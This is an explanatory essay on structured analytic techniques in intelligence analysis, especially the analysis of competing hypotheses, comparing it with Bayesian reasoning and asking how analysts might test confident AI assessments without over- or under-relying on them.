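# Structured analytic techniques and deference to AI assessments in intelligence analysis

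## Intelligence analysis, structured techniques and AI assessments

Structured analytic techniques (SATs) are written, step-by-step methods for laying out and testing the reasoning behind an intelligence judgement. Agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia teach them to analysts, chiefly to counter reasoning errors that psychologists have found in people of every profession. AI systems can now produce intelligence judgements as well. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, is developing a policy framework to speed the adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). An AI assessment is a judgement about the world, with or without a stated probability, that an AI system produces and an analyst reads. Adapted versions of the techniques might help the analyst challenge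 a confident AI assessment, or they might only add paperwork.

### What an analyst produces

Officials ask intelligence analysts questions such as whether a government will test a missile this month or who paid for an attack, and somebody is often trying to hide the answer. Analysts work from intercepted messages, satellite images, informants' reports and newspapers, and some of this material may have been planted to mislead them. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, the US government's manual of structured analytic techniques (SATs), describes such information as incomplete and ambiguous, and warns that adversaries may conceal their intentions, their capabilities or both.

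In the United States, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, prescribes how analysts express a judgement. The analyst states how likely the event is, using one of seven bands of words. "Very unlikely" means 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80%, and so on up to 99%. If the analyst also gives a confidence level, it describes how well founded the judgement is, based on the number and reliability of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Confidence can be high even when likelihood is not, as when one is highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. ODNI therefore forbids putting the two in the same sentence. A judgement in the approved form might read: "The government will probably test a missile this month. Our confidence is low, because we rely on one informant."

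Anchoring, which means staying too close to the first estimate one sees, can spoil such a judgement without anyone noticing. Suppose an analyst starts the month with a colleague's figure of 20% for the missile test. A satellite then photographs fuel trucks at the launch site, and trucks are four times as likely to be there if a test is coming as if none is. This factor of four is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the starting odds of 20 to 80 by four gives 80 to 80, so the estimate should rise to 50%. An analyst who moves only to 30% has anchored on the colleague's figure and will still write "unlikely" where the evidence supports "roughly even chance".

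Confirmation bias is seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) reprints documents that offer a real case from the days before the war. Syrian units were massing opposite Israel, and on 3 October the CIA reported a Syrian officer's explanation that the army feared an Israeli attack. The next day the agencies' joint watch report repeated an existing judgement that major hostilities were unlikely. On 6 October, the day Egypt and Syria attacked, a CIA bulletin called a military adventure "suicidal" for Syria's president.

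An army is about as likely to mass troops at a border when it is preparing to defend itself as when it is about to attack. The likelihood ratio is close to one, so the build-up was not diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Reading it as a sign of defence meant treating it as support for an existing belief when it provided almost none. The documents cannot show what the analysts were thinking, but the pattern is consistent with this mistake.

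### The main techniques and the biases they target

In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce describe SATs as methods that make an analyst's thinking conscious and transparent, in the hope that the analyst or a colleague can then find the weak step. The Primer teaches twelve of them.

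The best-known structured technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. It is meant to counter confirmation bias. In 1973, an analyst using ACH would have given the Syrian tanks much the same rating under "defence" and "attack", and would have seen on paper that the tanks did not help to decide between the two.

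A key assumptions check belongs at the start of a project. The analyst writes down every premise the current view depends on, challenges each one, and keeps only those that must be true for the view to be correct. The check mainly counters anchoring on an inherited view, whose premises are so familiar that nobody states them. *A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates it with the hunt for the Washington sniper in 2002, where an explicit check could have stopped investigators from narrowing their profile of the suspect too soon.

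In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best possible case against a view that the group holds strongly. The technique is meant to counter groupthink, the preference for consensus that discourages members from voicing other interpretations, and the confirmation bias of a team that has long held one answer. *Devil's Advocacy*, a summary of the Primer's guidance, also recommends it for questions that the agency must get right.

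In a premortem, the team supposes that some months have passed and its judgement has proved badly wrong, and each member writes down how that happened. The exercise counters overconfidence and makes it acceptable for doubters to speak. The Primer does not list the premortem by name, but it includes a similar technique, "What if?" analysis, in which analysts assume that an unexpected event has happened and explain how it could have come about.

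In the Primer, red teaming means reasoning from the adversary's point of view. This counters mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would behave as one's own would. Others use the term for almost any organised challenge. The British defence ministry's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) covers fast, simple techniques that people at any level of an organisation can use against their own biases.

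The director of Australia's National Intelligence Academy, writing for the APS Academy, claims only that slower and more systematic thinking gives analysts a better chance of mitigating bias, and agencies do not promise that structured techniques remove it. In the same article, the director describes a precaution relevant to AI, which is that groups often brainstorm in silence so that the first idea mentioned does not anchor everyone else.

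### How the techniques became standard

Proposals to build challenge into intelligence analysis predate the term "structured analytic techniques." After the surprise of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies must build "an automatic challenge" into their analysis. According to Marchio, Colby's staff spent most of a year on a proposal, but the initiative ended without a decision. The staff interviewed the managers who would have to work with it, and most of them disliked the idea of a permanent devil's advocate. Some objected that role-playing drives the advocate to increasingly extreme positions. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a rival view that the agencies had no basis for accepting. The staff also observed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to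 have any real effect.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986 to explain laboratory findings about human judgement in language they could use. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, he argues that major intelligence failures usually happen because analysts discount information that does not fit what they think, not because the information was never collected. Jack Davis adds in his introduction to the book that awareness of a bias does little by itself to cure it. If that is right, telling analysts to keep an open mind is not enough, and a written procedure at least gives them steps to follow.

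The procedures remained optional for years, according to Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. That changed after the attacks of September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed a mistaken judgement that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. The Primer lists that judgement among assumptions that went unchallenged, along with the 1941 belief that Japan would avoid all-out war. After September 2001, the CIA set up a Red Cell, a standing unit for contrary analysis. In 2005 the agency's training school replaced the label "alternative analysis" with "structured analytic techniques", according to Myers (2021) in *Bias in Analysis 2.0*, a student essay that draws on a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson.

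Mandel and colleagues also write that Congress mandated the use of SATs in 2004, but the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* does not support this. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to establish a process and assign responsibility for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis (commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis')" "as appropriate". Section 1019 provides for regular reviews of finished reports, which should cover, among other things, whether the reports included alternative analyses "where appropriate". Neither section mentions SATs, and an agency could comply with both without filling in a matrix. The confusion is understandable because intelligence professionals use the terms loosely. Marchio himself takes "alternative analysis" to include devil's advocacy, red teams and other SATs.

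The agencies supplied the detail. The Primer's current edition dates from March 2009, but an earlier version must have existed by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a companion volume, DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). ODNI first published Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. The directive requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", consider contrary information, and assess plausible alternative hypotheses. It too names no technique. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, ODNI's directive on AI, leaves analytic bias to Directive 203 and its guidance, but Directive 203 contains no provision on AI.

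### Four outcomes of advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to give it less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide the errors of automation bias into commission and omission. In intelligence work, an error of commission would be adopting a wrong AI assessment, and an error of omission would be never looking into a possibility that the AI system did not raise. Their example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

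Crossing the quality of the advice with the analyst's response gives four outcomes.

| | Analyst follows it | Analyst rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI assessment is right** | Correct judgement | Under-reliance |
| **AI assessment is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught |

Deference means adopting an AI assessment without testing it. Whether it leads to a correct judgement or to over-reliance depends on whether the assessment is right. A case of over-reliance does not prove automation bias, because an analyst who gives a system that is right nine times in ten exactly the weight it deserves will still sometimes accept its wrong assessments.

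A technique that only makes analysts more suspicious can reduce their accuracy. Suppose an AI gives 100 yes-or-no assessments, of which 80 are right. An analyst who always defers gets 80 correct answers. If a new procedure leads analysts to reject 30% of assessments regardless of merit and answer the opposite, they reject 6 of the 20 wrong ones and 24 of the 80 right ones. They now follow wrong advice in 14 cases instead of 20, which looks like success if over-reliance is the only measure, but their correct answers fall from 80 to 62. A more discerning procedure that led them to reject 10 wrong assessments and 4 right ones would give 86 correct answers.

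In general, if a share *p* of the assessments is right, rejecting some of them improves accuracy only when

P(reject | wrong) / P(reject | right) > *p* / (1 − *p*).

The left side is again a likelihood ratio, with the analyst's rejection as evidence that the machine has erred. The ratio must exceed 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time, and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. So the better the AI system, the more selective a useful check has to be. Good systems may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

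In real cases, a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm, so a check that lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having. An analyst with doubts can also lower a probability or ask for more collection instead of reversing the answer. But in all these cases, analysts need some ability to tell right advice from wrong, and counting how often they reject advice does not measure that ability.

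### An analyst's own belief and an assessment from outside

Heuer wrote for people who already hold a view and need help doubting it. Such an analyst knows roughly which reports she read, which she set aside and where she guessed, and a structured technique gets her to write this down. An AI assessment reaches her finished, with the conclusion drawn, the evidence selected and the argument fluently written. Kahn and colleagues note that the errors of present systems are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. The analyst can list the assumptions stated in the text, but it is harder for her to identify those left out, and the written argument may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

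The order of the biases may also change. An analyst with no opinion yet has nothing to confirm, so she first risks anchoring on the AI's figure, much as a group anchors on the first idea spoken aloud. Confirmation bias can follow once she has adopted the assessment as her own.

There are reasons to expect the techniques to work anyway. People defend their own ideas, so analysts may find an outsider's claim easier to challenge. They also evaluate outside claims routinely. Directive 203 already has them describe the credibility of their sources, including possible deception, and they could treat an AI assessment as one more report of uncertain reliability. How well the techniques work then depends largely on what other information the analyst has. She can use an assumptions check or a matrix to test the assessment if she can read the underlying reports or knows of a hypothesis the system never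 considered. If she has only the system's own summary, she can rearrange the assessment but can hardly test it.

Researchers have mostly studied SATs and the use of AI advice separately. In a typical SAT experiment, people judge hypotheses from a file of evidence with no machine involved. People in experiments on AI advice typically decide whether to follow a machine, without using an SAT. Findings about SATs therefore apply to AI assessments only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest when the analyst has not formed her own belief.

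## How the analysis of competing hypotheses works, and what an AI assessment does to it

Heuer designed ACH to break a habit he saw in most analysts. They pick the answer that looks most likely, check whether the available information supports it, and stop once it does. Decision analysts call this satisficing, taking the first satisfactory answer instead of looking for the best one. Satisficing misleads analysts because much of the information that supports the favoured answer usually fits other answers as well. Heuer sets out eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter of his book that introduces the method.

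1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group whose members see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include your own assumptions, and things that ought to have happened but have not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working along one row at a time, rate each item as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant under each hypothesis.
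4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and take out evidence that does not help to decide between them.
5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses by the evidence against them.
6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if its few most important items were wrong, misread or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones you reject.
8. Name future events that would show the judgement to be going wrong.

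When analysts shorten the list of hypotheses in step 1, Heuer wants them to drop only those that some evidence contradicts and to keep those that merely lack support. His main example of an unsupported hypothesis worth keeping is deception, because an adversary who plans a deception well leaves little evidence of it.

Heuer thinks analysts are most likely to overlook or misunderstand step 3. Working across the row makes the analyst ask whether an item would also turn up if a different hypothesis were true, which shows her which evidence is diagnostic.

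The scoring rule in step 5 counts only the minuses. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely. The pluses matter far less, because anyone can list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Later versions use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. In an example from Mandel and colleagues with five items of evidence, one hypothesis gets four ratings of +2 and one of −2, while its rival gets three zeros, one +1 and one −1. The rival ranks higher because its negative total is −1 rather than −2, although hardly any evidence supports it. Heuer calls the count a rough ranking and insists that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision.

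### The same evidence under ACH and under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical account of how far evidence should shift belief from one hypothesis to another. The CIA once sponsored research on using it, and an analyst who took part, Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, writes it as R = PL. P is the odds before the latest item of evidence, L is the likelihood ratio of that item, and R is the revised odds. If several items are independent of one another under each hypothesis, their ratios simply multiply:

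revised odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × …

Suppose an army is gathering at a border, either for an exercise (A) or for an attack (B). Before reading four reports, an analyst thinks the two are equally likely.

| Evidence | Probability under A, exercise | Probability under B, attack | ACH mark against | Likelihood ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops at the border | 0.8 | 0.8 | neither | 1 |
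| Field hospitals | 0.1 | 0.6 | A | 6 |
| Soldiers' leave continues | 0.6 | 0.3 | B | 0.5 |
| No blood supplies moved | 0.6 | 0.3 | B | 0.5 |

If the analyst gives a hypothesis one mark for each item that is unlikely under it, A gets one mark and B gets two, so ACH favours the exercise. To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the numbers in the last column: 1 × 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of 60%.

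The methods disagree because a mark records that an item is unlikely but not how unlikely. Field hospitals are six times as likely before an attack as before an exercise, which outweighs two items that each halve the odds of an attack. The finer scale only partly solves this. If the analyst gives −2 for a probability of 0.1 and −1 for a probability of 0.3, the two hypotheses tie at −2.

Analysts can avoid this problem by following Heuer's suggestion to write in each cell the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true. They then have the two probability columns above, and need only prior odds and some multiplication to apply Bayes' rule.

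### Where an AI assessment can enter

If an AI system answers "exercise", the analyst can treat that answer as a hypothesis, add it as a row of evidence, or let the system rate the cells for her.

When the AI's answer is used as a hypothesis, it is only a column heading and doesn't count as evidence. Analysts rate "exercise" against the same four reports as "attack", and Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 40%. This is the safest of the three uses, and it is valuable if the system suggests something nobody had considered, because people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, according to research Heuer cites. But if the system supplies the whole list, an explanation it missed has no column, so analysts won't rate it, however carefully they rate the others.

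If the analyst enters the AI's answer as a row of evidence, it needs a likelihood ratio like any other item. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the four reports. It answers "exercise" before 80% of exercises and before 20% of attacks, so the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The odds of an attack fall from 1.5 to 0.375, and its probability falls from 60% to about 27%.

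The 80% figure has to hold for attacks and exercises separately, and attacks may be too rare to check this. If nine in ten build-ups are exercises, a system that always answers "exercise" is right 90% of the time. But its answer has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it should not change an analyst's estimate of whether a build-up will lead to an attack.

Suppose instead that the system only reread the four reports the analyst has already counted. Given those reports, it would have answered "exercise" whether or not an attack was coming, so B should stay at 60%. If she still gives the answer its own row and applies the ratio of 0.25, she counts the same evidence twice and lowers B to 27%.

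In both situations, the analyst writes "AI assessment: exercise" at the side of the matrix and marks it inconsistent with an attack, which now has three marks against it, while the exercise has one. The usual ACH software lets her rate each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low, but ACH has no guidance on items that depend on one another, as Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. A credibility rating would not help anyway, because even a flawless rereading of old reports should not get its own row. The mistake is also a natural one. Karvetski and Mandel mention an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent.

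*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that applies Bayesian reasoning to informants, defines sources as independent when no information passes between them. In its example, two informants each say they are only guessing a seven-digit code, and both name the same number. Neither is reliable, but the chance of such a coincidence is one in ten million, so the analyst has learned the code, unless both informants repeated a familiar number such as a taxi firm's.

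A system that has read an informant's report fails this test and cannot corroborate the informant. Two systems that have read the same file cannot corroborate each other either. Such systems can only pass information on, and the essay multiplies the reliabilities along the chain. If a report has a reliability of 0.5 and the next link passes it on with a reliability of 0.9, the resulting reliability is 0.45.

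Many systems will fall in between, having read the analyst's four reports and others she has not seen. She can ask for the others and give each one a row in the matrix, which agrees with Heuer's advice in step 6 to go back to the original material rather than rely on someone else's interpretation. If she cannot get them, she has to estimate how much the system's answer adds to what she already knows. Suppose that, given her four reports, the system had a 0.7 chance of answering "exercise" if it was an exercise and a 0.5 chance if an attack was coming. The probability of an attack falls only from 60% to 52%.

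A reader of the finished matrix is least likely to notice the AI's influence when the system has rated the cells. Suppose the system favours an exercise and rates the field hospitals at 0.4 under A instead of 0.1, on the grounds that armies also practise treating casualties. The ratio for that row drops from 6 to 1.5, and the odds of an attack fall to 0.375. That is a probability of 27%, the same as before, but now it results from changing a single cell. The system may be right about field hospitals, and if so the analyst should want its reason, which she can check against past exercises. But if she simply accepts the ratings, the matrix will contain the AI's view, and a reviewer will mistake it for a record of her own reasoning.

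Zlotnick describes the opposite division of labour. In the CIA's trials, analysts judged the likelihood ratio of each item and a machine multiplied them, because some research suggested that people appraise single items better than they sum up a body of evidence. An analyst who lets an AI system fill in the cells hands over the part that Zlotnick expected people to do well.

### The theoretical criticisms and the replies

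Much of the theoretical criticism of ACH comes from David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist who studies human judgement, and his co-authors. They suspect that the scoring rule rests on a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. Popper meant universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A single contrary report will rarely refute a claim about one case, such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon".

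In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, Niemoczynski (2025) adds that a hypothesis may survive only because nobody has found the evidence against it. He imagines six items of evidence on whether India is testing nuclear weapons. ACH favours natural seismic activity, because two items count against it and three count against each of the other hypotheses. Niemoczynski's own method, which rates from 1 to 5 how well each hypothesis fits each item and adds up the ratings, puts concealed testing ahead, 20 points to 15.

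Niemoczynski's example is weaker than his argument, because three of its six items concern seismic activity in the same region, so his total may count much the same information three times. He also faults ACH for treating missing evidence as refutation, though Heuer expressly warns against this. Heuer uses India's actual tests of 1998 to argue that, before writing that there is no evidence of a coming test, an analyst should ask whether she could expect to see any if India were hiding one. Niemoczynski quotes a description of ACH as an application of Popper's philosophy, but it comes from Pherson, Heuer's later co-author. Heuer himself concedes that the scientific method cannot apply in full to intuitive judgement.

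None of this fixes the count itself, which ignores supporting evidence that Bayes' rule would use. Analysts may sense this flaw. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that 20 of 25 analysts newly trained in the technique counted consistent evidence anyway.

Mandel and colleagues also object that the method leaves "consistent" undefined. It could mean how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two resemble each other. The choice can reverse a rating. Field hospitals have a probability of 0.1 if the army is on exercise, so one analyst marks them inconsistent with A. Her colleague knows that nine in ten such build-ups are exercises, calculates that an exercise is still 60% likely given the field hospitals, and marks them consistent.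 Heuer's optional question for each cell specifies the first meaning, and Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that a British defence handbook explicitly includes the same question, which gives analysts who follow it a definition.

The colleague was at least using a base rate, meaning how often such build-ups turn out to be exercises, but ACH has no step for this. If one build-up in ten precedes an attack, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the four reports raise the probability of an attack to only 14%. ACH would still favour the exercise by two marks to one, which would now be correct, but only by luck. An analyst could enter the base rate as a row, since Heuer tells analysts to list their assumptions along with the evidence, but few seem to think of it. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took account of base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 who used whatever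 method they liked.

Dependence between items causes trouble even before an AI assessment is added. A general who wants to hide an attack may both let leave continue and keep the blood supplies where they are, so the two quiet signs come from one decision. Suppose that, if an attack is coming and leave continues, the chance that no blood has moved is 0.6 rather than 0.3. The blood-supply row then has a ratio of 1, and the probability of an attack is 75% instead of 60%. ACH still puts two marks against the attack. According to Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, the matrix discourages analysts from looking for such links because it has them evaluate one item at a time.

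Defenders of ACH can fairly answer that Bayes' rule does not solve this problem. Zlotnick found the same difficulty in the CIA's research. After weeks of threats and military alerts, an analyst may already assume that a large power is putting heavy pressure on its small neighbour. A report of troops moving to the border then barely shifts the odds of an invasion, because the movement seems about as likely without an invasion as with one. He concluded that such problems affect every kind of intelligence analysis. An analyst who uses Bayes' rule avoids combining her judgements badly, but the judgements can still be wrong.

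Another worry is that ACH overcorrects analysts' judgments. Heuer writes that analysts commonly become less sure of what they thought they knew, and in another chapter, *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, that they usually end up taking the "unlikely" scenario a little more seriously. He counts this as a gain, which it is for someone who was overconfident, but Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work that found strategic intelligence forecasts to be underconfident. In their 2024 paper, Dhami and colleagues mention a possible "disconfirmation" bias and repeat Chang and Tetlock's (2016) warning that structured techniques may lead analysts to over-compensate for one bias and fall into its opposite.

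Chang, Berdini and colleagues complain in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that agencies attend to bias, which pushes judgements in one direction, but neglect noise, which is unsystematic scatter among judgements that ought to agree. A technique with many steps may add noise, because each step leaves choices to the analyst. In the border example, a small difference in the cut-off reverses the conclusion. An analyst who marks only probabilities below 0.25 puts one mark against the exercise and none against the attack, while the colleague who also marks 0.3 reaches the opposite conclusion.

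Some defenders value the technique less for its accuracy than for the record it leaves. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that even if the gains in accuracy are modest, reviewers can compare a structured assessment with later events and help analysts improve. Heuer adds that colleagues who disagree can use the matrix to find exactly where they differ. This can help even when the total is wrong. For example, two analysts who disagree about the border might discover that they differ only about the field hospitals. Gustafson also says that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, but that is a claim about accuracy and needs evidence that the technique improves it.

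A table of probabilities would leave at least as good a record as a table of pluses and minuses. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, 2026) proposes bringing structured techniques and forecasting methods closer together, which would mean improving the techniques rather than abandoning them.

### Whether a check on one's own beliefs works on advice

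The best reason to expect ACH to help against a confident AI assessment is that how likely the evidence is under a hypothesis does not depend on who proposed the hypothesis. An analyst can satisfice on a machine's answer just as she would on her own hunch. She reads that the army is on exercise, sees that the troops, the leave and the blood supplies all fit, and stops. If she worked across the rows of the matrix, she would see that the troops fit an attack equally well and that the field hospitals outweigh the other two items together.

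Zlotnick's account suggests a further advantage. He thinks an analyst who assumes each hypothesis in turn and asks only how likely the evidence would be does not need to defend positions she has already put on record. With an AI assessment she may have no such position, and could perhaps rate the cells even more honestly. But if attachment to one's own view is a large part of what ACH corrects, ACH has less to correct when the view came from a machine. The remaining problem is anchoring, and none of the eight steps has the analyst write down her own estimate before she sees someone else's.

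Heuer's advice for an analyst who disagrees with her matrix is a more serious problem. He tells her that she must have left out something that influences her thinking, and that she should go back and add it. This is sensible for an experienced analyst with her own view, because it brings out knowledge she had not written down. But if an analyst has just read a confident AI assessment, the missing influence may be that assessment. For example, if the AI judged an attack unlikely and her matrix points to one, she may feel that the matrix is wrong and adjust its cells until the result matches the AI's assessment.

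Zlotnick noticed a similar drift with human sources. An analyst who thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to ship missiles to Cuba would find it hard to believe refugees who claimed to have seen them.

ACH also has no step for judging how reliable an adviser is, a question that hardly arises when analysts test their own hunches. With the border assessment, the choice between 27% and 60% depended entirely on how often the system is right and what it had read. A matrix can show the analyst what her four reports support, but not whether she should trust a system that has read four thousand. If that system is usually right, she may fill in a careful matrix from her few reports, reject the assessment and so under-rely on the system. ACH's tendency to make unlikely alternatives look more likely would also push her toward rejecting the assessment.

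The case for applying ACH to AI advice is strongest when the analyst has her own evidence and rates it before she reads the AI's assessment, because the assessment then cannot bias her ratings. If she puts the probability of an attack at 60% and the system's answer is "exercise", she can look for the report or rating that explains the difference and check it.

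## Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies in several countries teach ACH, but few researchers have tested it. A reader's notes on a review of the research, posted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024), list seven papers that draw on only six groups of participants. Three of those groups included a total of 69 people with intelligence experience. None of the experiments involved an AI system.

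### Whether ACH reduces bias

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the first test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, run for MITRE, an American research corporation. The researchers recruited 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them what caused the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy had considered three explanations: a sailor rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. The cause has never been settled, so the researchers could pick 60 items of real evidence and control how strongly the set supported each explanation.

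Participants read the evidence in four batches and after each batch divided 100 points among the explanations. Half first completed an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The others rated the evidence only at the end. The researchers measured confirmation bias by correlating the points a participant gave an explanation with how favourably she rated the next batch of evidence for it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Both groups were biased, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

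Participants mostly agreed on which explanation a piece of evidence supported, but gave it more weight when it supported what they already believed. They rarely mistook evidence against their favourite explanation for evidence in its favour.

ACH seemed to help people who had never worked as analysts. Among them, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among those who had worked as analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that was not significant. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published the experiment again in a journal under the same title and stressed this contrast, but the inexperienced group included only seven people who used ACH and five who did not. The significance test also counted each person nine times, once for each explanation in each of three rounds, although one person's ratings are hardly independent of one another.

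Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH taught to British agencies. According to Karvetski and Mandel, she found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, in which people give a report more or less weight depending on when they read it. According to the notes on Hypothesis, her sample was seven British intelligence staff and 39 university staff and students. With so few participants, she was likely to detect only a large effect.

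Maegherman and colleagues tested a larger sample of 191 law students, and Dhami and colleagues summarise the results in their 2024 paper. The students read a case file suggesting that a suspect was guilty and then chose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH, while the other only read about cognitive bias. Both groups asked more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and both lowered their estimates of his guilt to similar levels. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100. The students showed little confirmation bias even without ACH, so there was little for the technique to correct.

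In the same paper, Dhami and colleagues report two studies of their own. The first tested only the layout of the matrix. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university 12 items of evidence, already rated for and against two hypotheses. If a strong rating counts double, hypothesis A had 9 points for and 10 against, while B had 6 for and 4 against. Anyone who chose A had probably looked only at the supporting evidence. With the usual ACH layout, which has hypotheses across the top, 61.8% chose A, compared with 67.3% with plain text and 39.2% when the rows and columns were swapped.

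They suggest that people take in everything about one hypothesis more easily when it runs along a row. These participants made no ratings, so the experiment could not show whether Heuer's comparison across hypotheses helps the person who fills in the matrix. Their task was closer to that of an analyst who receives a matrix an AI system has already filled in. If she reads it as these participants did, she may well add up the evidence for each hypothesis and overlook the evidence against it.

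Professional analysts may read the ACH layout better. In the second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems in the usual ACH layout, without training in ACH. Only 19.4% relied on supporting evidence alone, 14.5% relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH prescribes, and 66.1% weighed both.

The researchers then added information about how credible each source was, meant to reverse the answer. Of the people who weighed both kinds of evidence, 98% changed their answer, but only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence did. This seems to count against ACH's scoring rule, though the design of the problem may partly explain it. If one weights high, medium and low credibility as 3, 2 and 1 and counts only the contrary evidence, the two hypotheses tie at 10 points each, so someone could take careful account of credibility and still have no reason to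 switch.

The MITRE and Dutch results suggest that experienced analysts have less confirmation bias for ACH to remove, but the former analysts in the MITRE experiment still gave extra weight to evidence for their favourite explanation. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that pools earlier experiments, finds no compelling evidence that such biases work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere.

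### The trial with 50 British analysts

Reducing bias is only useful if it makes judgements more accurate. The most direct test of whether ACH improves accuracy is a trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Mandel and colleagues (2018) reported the analysts' final judgements, and Dhami and colleagues (2019) examined their written working. The analysts were 28 years old on average and had about 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose half of them to take the organisation's half-day course in ACH before the test and then follow all eight steps. The other half could tackle the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

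All the analysts had to say which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts knew 12 facts about the man and how common each was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The story included a truth serum, so the analysts didn't have to consider whether he was lying. The researchers compared the probabilities the analysts gave with the answer from Bayes' rule, which was 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

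On average, the ACH group's probabilities were off by 0.26, or 26 percentage points, and the control group's by 0.21. Random numbers would have been off by 0.33. The difference between the groups was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 in ACH's favour to 0.11 against it. The trial therefore makes a large benefit from ACH on this problem unlikely, but it does not establish that ACH made analysts less accurate. The researchers would have needed about 80 analysts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they saw.

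ACH is supposed to rank hypotheses rather than produce exact probabilities, but it did not improve the ranking either. Nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group picked the right tribe, compared with eight of the 24 in the control group. Only one of the 25 put all four tribes in the right order, compared with two of the 16 control analysts who ranked all four.

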